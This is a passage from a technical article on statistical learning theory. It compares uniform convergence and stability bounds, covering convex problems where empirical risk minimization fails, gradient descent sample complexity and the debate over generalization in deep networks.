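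However, the class must not depend on the data. A tuning rule that adds input features until the training loss is low enough can choose a model outside the original class. The bound then has to cover the largest class the rule might reach, or one can divide $\delta$ among the classes. The choice of class also shows why the coin-flip algorithm is unreliable. Any class that contains all the algorithm's possible outputs contains, for every training set, the model that memorized that set, so $G$ is always at least 1/2.

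### Convex problems where the largest gap does not shrink

An exponential tail keeps $G$ close to its mean, but the mean can be large. In binary classification and in regression with bounded losses, this cannot happen if the problem is learnable, because such a problem is learnable for every distribution only if uniform convergence holds. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues showed in 2010 that some convex problems are learnable without uniform convergence.

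In their example, a model is a vector $h$ of length at most 1 in $d$ dimensions. Each training example marks every coordinate independently with probability 1/2. The loss is the length of $h$ after setting the unmarked coordinates to zero. This loss is convex and 1-Lipschitz, and the best model is the zero vector, with a loss of 0.

A given coordinate is unmarked in all $n$ examples with probability $2^{-n}$. With $d = 2^n$ coordinates, at least one is unmarked in all of them with probability above 0.63. The unit vector along that coordinate has a training loss of 0 and a true loss of 1/2, so $G$ is at least 1/2. In infinitely many dimensions, such a coordinate exists almost surely for every $n$, so $G$ does not shrink as $n$ grows.

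The zero vector also has a training loss of 0 here, so an ERM that happens to choose it could still succeed. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore added a small term that gives the training loss a single minimizer. That minimizer has a true loss of at least 1/2, while the lowest achievable true loss is at most 0.01. Every ERM now fails at every sample size. The problem is still learnable because regularized fitting has $\gamma = 4/(\lambda n)$ in any number of dimensions.

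The penalty works because it makes the algorithm stable. A common explanation for such penalties is that they restrict the class to short vectors, but this does not explain the result here, since even among vectors of length at most $r$, the largest gap is at least $r/2$. A fixed length limit also cannot replace the penalty. In the general form of the problem, the loss measures the distance to an unknown centre, and $r$ has to shrink to 0 if the centre is the zero vector but approach 1 if it is a unit vector. The penalty works in both cases.

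### How many examples an ERM needs

*Generalization of ERM in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Feldman, 2016) reduced the number of dimensions in the example from $2^n$ to $6n$, which may make it more relevant in practice. For 10,000 training examples, $2^n$ is a number with 3,011 digits, and $6n$ is 60,000.

The construction uses $2^{d/6}$ unit vectors at least 60 degrees apart. Each training example marks each of these directions independently with probability 1/2. The loss of a model $x$ is the larger of 1/2 and its largest projection onto a marked direction. A model equal to one of the directions has a loss of 1 if the example marks it and 1/2 if not, so its true loss is 3/4. If $n$ is at most $d/6$, there are at least $2^n$ directions, and each stays unmarked in all $n$ examples with probability $2^{-n}$. With probability above 1/2, at least one direction stays unmarked in all $n$ examples.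 The model equal to that direction has the lowest possible training loss, 1/2, but an excess loss of 1/4.

More generally, Feldman proved that uniform convergence to accuracy $\varepsilon$ requires on the order of $d/\varepsilon^2$ examples, which matches the known upper bound up to logarithms. Feldman also showed that ERM needs on the order of $d/\varepsilon$ examples. The linear dependence on $d$ remains if the losses are smooth, if the objective includes a penalty on the sum of the absolute parameter values, or if each loss can be computed in time proportional to $d$. For convex losses that lie between 0 and 1 but can be arbitrarily steep, an ERM can fail even in two dimensions, no matter how many examples it is given.

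Feldman left open whether ERM needs fewer examples than uniform convergence. Carmon, Livni and Yehudayoff (2023), in *The Sample Complexity Of ERMs In Stochastic Convex Optimization*, proved that it does by showing that $d/\varepsilon + 1/\varepsilon^2$ examples are enough for every ERM, up to logarithmic factors.

Their proof takes each example's loss and subtracts its tangent plane at the best model. Because the loss is convex, the remainder is never negative. If the best model has length below 1, the mean of the remainder equals the excess loss. For a model with an excess loss of $2\varepsilon$, the average remainder on the training set falls below $\varepsilon$ with probability at most $e^{-c\varepsilon n}$ for some constant $c$. This is like telling a coin that lands heads with probability $2\varepsilon$ from one with probability $\varepsilon$, which takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon$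 flips, rather than the $1/\varepsilon^2$ needed to tell $1/2+\varepsilon$ from $1/2-\varepsilon$. A union bound over a grid of about $(1/\varepsilon)^d$ models then gives the term $d/\varepsilon$. The tangent planes contribute $1/\varepsilon^2$ in any dimension, because their average slope fluctuates by only about $1/\sqrt n$.

The next table compares the orders for a million parameters and an accuracy of 0.01, leaving out constants and logarithms.

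| Guarantee | Order of n | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Training and true loss agree for every model | $d/\varepsilon^2$ | 10 billion |
| Every ERM has a small excess loss | $d/\varepsilon + 1/\varepsilon^2$ | 100 million |
| Regularized fitting has a small excess loss | $1/\varepsilon^2$ | 10,000 |

At a given $n$, uniform convergence gives an accuracy of $\sqrt{d/n}$ and stability gives $1/\sqrt n$. Feldman and Vondrák cite this factor of $\sqrt d$ as the advantage of stability. The worst ERM has an excess loss of order $d/n + 1/\sqrt n$, which matches the order of the stability bound once $n$ exceeds $d^2$. In the general theorem of Carmon and colleagues, the failure probability appears only in a term of order $\log(1/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$, so high confidence does not multiply the term that depends on the dimension.

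### Gradient descent and models with very low training loss

These results matter more in practice because gradient descent does not always avoid the bad minimizers. According to *The Dimension Strikes Back with Gradients* (2024), standard gradient descent on the full training set needs at least on the order of $\sqrt d$ examples for some convex problems. *The Sample Complexity of Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2024) strengthened this by showing that gradient descent can do as badly as the worst ERM, with an excess loss of order $d/n + 1/\sqrt n$.

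Neither result contradicts the stability bounds for gradient descent, which assumed smooth losses. Without smoothness, the best known bound on the mean estimation error after $T$ steps of size $\eta$ is of order

$$\eta\sqrt T + \frac{\eta T}{n}.$$

The usual step size for fast training, $\eta = 1/\sqrt T$, makes the first term equal to 1. With $T = n^2$ and $\eta = n^{-3/2}$, both terms and the shortfall in training loss are of order $1/\sqrt n$. For 10,000 examples, that means 100 million steps of size one millionth.

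One-pass SGD reaches the optimal order of excess loss on these problems with far fewer steps. But *The Dimension Strikes Back with Gradients* also shows that the training loss of one-pass SGD can be poor when $n$ is below the order of $\sqrt d$. In that case $\Delta$ is large and negative even though the model is good, so bounding $|\Delta|$ cannot explain why the method works.

In all of these constructions, some ERMs fail and others succeed. In *All ERMs Can Fail in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, Burla and Livni (2026) settled an open question by showing that every ERM can fail without exponentially many dimensions. They gave a problem in $6n$ dimensions where, with probability at least 1/2, every model whose training loss exceeds the minimum by at most a small multiple of $n^{-3/2}$ (about one millionth for 10,000 examples) has a large excess loss.

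The difficulty was making training move in the bad direction, which depends on the sample. Random linear terms in the loss cannot do this alone, because uniform convergence holds for linear losses and the noise cannot steer training in a different direction for each sample. Burla and Livni split the parameters into two blocks. Linear noise in the first block pulls it towards a vector that encodes which examples are in the training set. A convex term linking the blocks lowers the loss when the second block moves in the direction that is bad for that training set.

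Regularized fitting still succeeds on this problem because it stops about $1/\sqrt n$ short of the lowest training loss. The case between $n^{-3/2}$ and $n^{-1/2}$ is open. Burla and Livni also proved that the excess loss of gradient descent can reach order $\sqrt{\eta T/n^{3/2}}$ once $\eta T$ exceeds $\sqrt n$. At $n = 10{,}000$ and $\eta T = 1{,}000$, this is 0.03, while the term $\eta T/n$ in the upper bound is 0.1. Their lower bound does not cover smooth losses.

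### Is the contrast fair?

The usual comparison is between a guarantee for a whole class and a guarantee for one algorithm. In the infinite-dimensional convex problem, $G$ is almost surely at least 1/2, so its tail gives no useful bound on the error of a stable algorithm, which is small. Applying Chebyshev's inequality to the second-moment bound for that algorithm gives more information about its error than the tail of $G$ does.

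The statement about "most stability notions" also leaves out uniform stability, which has had a tail bound since 2002. After the upper bound of Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen, the bounds for uniform stability and uniform convergence differ in one term. Both include the sampling error, but uniform stability adds $\gamma\log(1/\delta)$ where uniform convergence adds $\mathbb{E}\,G$, which does not depend on $\delta$. The lower bound of Dewasurendra shows that the logarithm cannot be removed in general.

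For a convex problem with a million parameters and a hundred million examples, ignoring constants, the mean of $G$ is of order $\sqrt{d/n} = 0.1$, while an algorithm with $\gamma = 1/\sqrt n$ has a stability term of 0.0014 at $\delta = 10^{-6}$. The stability term would reach 0.1 only at a failure probability of about $10^{-434}$. However, the published constant of about 90 raises the stability term to 0.12, so at this problem size its better order does not yet guarantee a smaller bound.

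Uniform stability is a demanding condition. Suppose someone picks the best of 1,000 classifiers using 10,000 training examples. Uniform convergence limits the error to 0.025 at $\delta = 0.01$. Uniform stability gives no information because $\gamma$ is 1, as it is for every deterministic classifier that depends on its data.

Randomization removes this obstacle. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show that every learnable problem has a randomized algorithm that is uniformly stable on average over its random choices. It takes any algorithm that learns the problem and trains it on $\sqrt n$ examples drawn at random from the training set. With 10,000 examples it draws 100, so a given example is among them with probability at most 1%. For losses between 0 and 1, replacing that example changes the average loss at any point by at most 0.01. The training loss is also close to the lowest possible, because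 the original algorithm learns under every distribution, including the uniform distribution over the training set. However, the model learns from only 100 of the 10,000 examples.

There are also convex problems where uniform convergence loses nothing. Feldman and Vondrak note in their 2018 paper that it gives tight bounds for generalized linear models, where the loss depends on the parameters only through a linear function of the input. The depot's problem is similarly simple. For a constant prediction $w$, the gap between true and training loss is

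$$R_w - \hat R_w = \Big(\mathbb{E}z^2 - \frac1n\sum_i z_i^2\Big) - 2w\Big(\mathbb{E}z - \frac1n\sum_i z_i\Big).$$

This is a straight line in $w$, so its absolute value is largest at $w = 0$ or $w = 1$. A union bound over those two predictions covers all the others. At $n = 10{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.01$, this bound limits the error of every prediction to 0.017, while the best stability bound for the depot's average gives 0.076.

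### The dispute over deep networks

Deep networks are the most disputed case. *From Approximation to Emergence* gives a bound of order $p\log p$ on the VC dimension of networks with $p$ parameters and threshold units, so a bound for the whole class becomes useful only when the examples outnumber the parameters. Zhang and co-authors showed in 2017 that SGD can fit large networks to random labels. Researchers responded by restricting the class to networks that training reaches, for example those whose parameters stay close to their initial values.

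Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, argued that this restriction cannot solve the problem. They first trained networks with five layers of 1,024 units on handwritten digits, one example at a time, until 99% of the training examples were classified correctly by a fixed margin. As the training set grew, the test error fell like $n^{-0.43}$. But the parameters moved further from their starting point, and bounds that depend on this distance grew like $n^{0.68}$. With ten times as much data, the test error falls by 63% while the bounds become almost five times as large. The bounds scaled better with larger batches.

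They then proved that, for certain linear classifiers and wide networks trained by gradient descent, any two-sided uniform convergence bound is at least about $1-\epsilon$, even for the smallest possible class. That class contains only models that the algorithm outputs, all with a true error of at most $\epsilon$.

A simplified version of their linear example shows why. Each example has a label $y = \pm1$, one signal coordinate equal to $sy$ for a small number $s$, and a million noise coordinates, each $+0.001$ or $-0.001$ at random. The classifier's weights are the sum of all training inputs, each multiplied by its label. With 10,000 training examples and a suitable $s$, the signal adds 0.5 to the score of the right label. The noise from other examples adds a random amount with standard deviation 0.1. When the classifier scores a training example, that example's own noise adds exactly 1.

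| Test point | Score of the right label | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New example | 0.5 ± 0.1 | right, except about 3 in 10 million |
| Training example | 1.5 ± 0.1 | right |
| Training example with its noise reversed | −0.5 ± 0.1 | wrong |

Reversing the noise in the whole training set gives a set that is exactly as likely as the original. A uniform convergence bound therefore has to hold on the reversed set too, including for the classifier trained on the original set. That classifier gets nearly every reversed example wrong, although its true error is almost 0, so the gap between the two errors is close to 1.

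In this example, replacing one training point changes the score at a new point by about 0.001. The score at the replaced point falls from 1.5 to 0.5, but the classification there is still correct, so the classifier is almost perfectly stable on average. Its uniform stability is nevertheless 1, because at some point near the decision boundary one replacement changes the classification. Uniform convergence, which must hold over all models, and uniform stability, which must hold over all training sets, therefore both fail here.

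The large gap in the example is also harmless, since the training loss on the reversed set is far above the true loss. One could bound only how far the true loss exceeds the training loss, but this is trivial for a class of models with a true error of at most $\epsilon$, because choosing that class already assumes the small error we want to prove. Nagarajan and Kolter add that PAC-Bayes bounds, which limit the average error of a randomly drawn model using the distance between its distribution and one fixed in advance, become nearly vacuous in their examples as well.

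Some replies kept uniform convergence but applied it differently. In 2020, Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy proposed applying it to a simpler substitute for the trained model. In the example above, the substitute could use only the signal coordinate. Only two such classifiers exist, so uniform convergence is easy to prove for them, and the better one agrees with the trained classifier on all but about 3 in 10 million new examples. In the same year, Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro proposed considering only models that fit the training set perfectly. This excludes the troublesome classifier when the reversed set is the training set, because it gets that set wrong. They showed for a linear regression problem that this weaker condition can explain good performance where ordinary uniform convergence cannot.

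Some of the disagreement is about what the result covers. Nagarajan's thesis, *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), repeats the paper's caveat that uniform convergence may still work for gradient descent with explicit regularization, such as a penalty on large weights. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) addresses the objection that uniform convergence is necessary for learnability in classification. Learnability requires success under every distribution, but the puzzle about deep networks concerns one algorithm on one distribution, and uniform convergence may fail to explain why that algorithm succeeds there.

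*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) states that whether such explanations apply to practical networks "remains unclear after much investigation", and cites five works with negative results and six with positive indications. Stability has not settled the question either, because with a constant step size, the stability bound for nonconvex gradient descent grows exponentially with the number of steps.

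### Combining the two approaches

Feldman and Vondrák mention that several works combine stability with uniform convergence. In 2019, Foster and co-authors developed a general version called hypothesis-set stability, in which the class of models $H_S$ may depend on the training set $S$ but must be $\beta$-stable. This means that whenever one example in $S$ changes, every model in the old class has a counterpart in the new class whose loss differs by at most $\beta$ at every point.

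For example, a first stage might use a stable method to compute a few features from the data. A second stage could then choose any linear model on those features, with as much tuning as the user likes. The analysis needs stability for the first stage, because the features depend on the data, and uniform convergence for the second, because the user can choose any linear model.

The basic tail bound follows from the same calculation as before. Let $G_S$ be the largest value of $R_h - \hat R_h$ over the models in $H_S$. When one example changes, moving to the counterpart changes the true loss and the training loss by at most $\beta$ each, and the replaced example contributes at most $L/n$. So $G_S$ has sensitivity $2\beta + L/n$, and except with probability $\delta$,

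$$G_S \le \mathbb{E}\,G_S + \left(2\beta\sqrt n + \frac{L}{\sqrt n}\right)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2}}.$$

If the class $H_S$ does not depend on the data, $\beta$ is 0 and the bound reduces to the one for uniform convergence. If $H_S$ contains only the algorithm's output, the bound reduces to the 2002 bound for uniform stability, including its factor $\sqrt n$.

When the second stage chooses among only $M$ options, a union bound avoids this factor. Each option, together with the first stage, is a uniformly stable algorithm, so the 2026 tail bound applies to it with failure probability $\delta/M$. Up to a constant, the error of whichever option the user picks is then at most

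$$\beta\log\frac{M}{\delta} + L\sqrt{\frac{\log(M/\delta)}{n}}.$$
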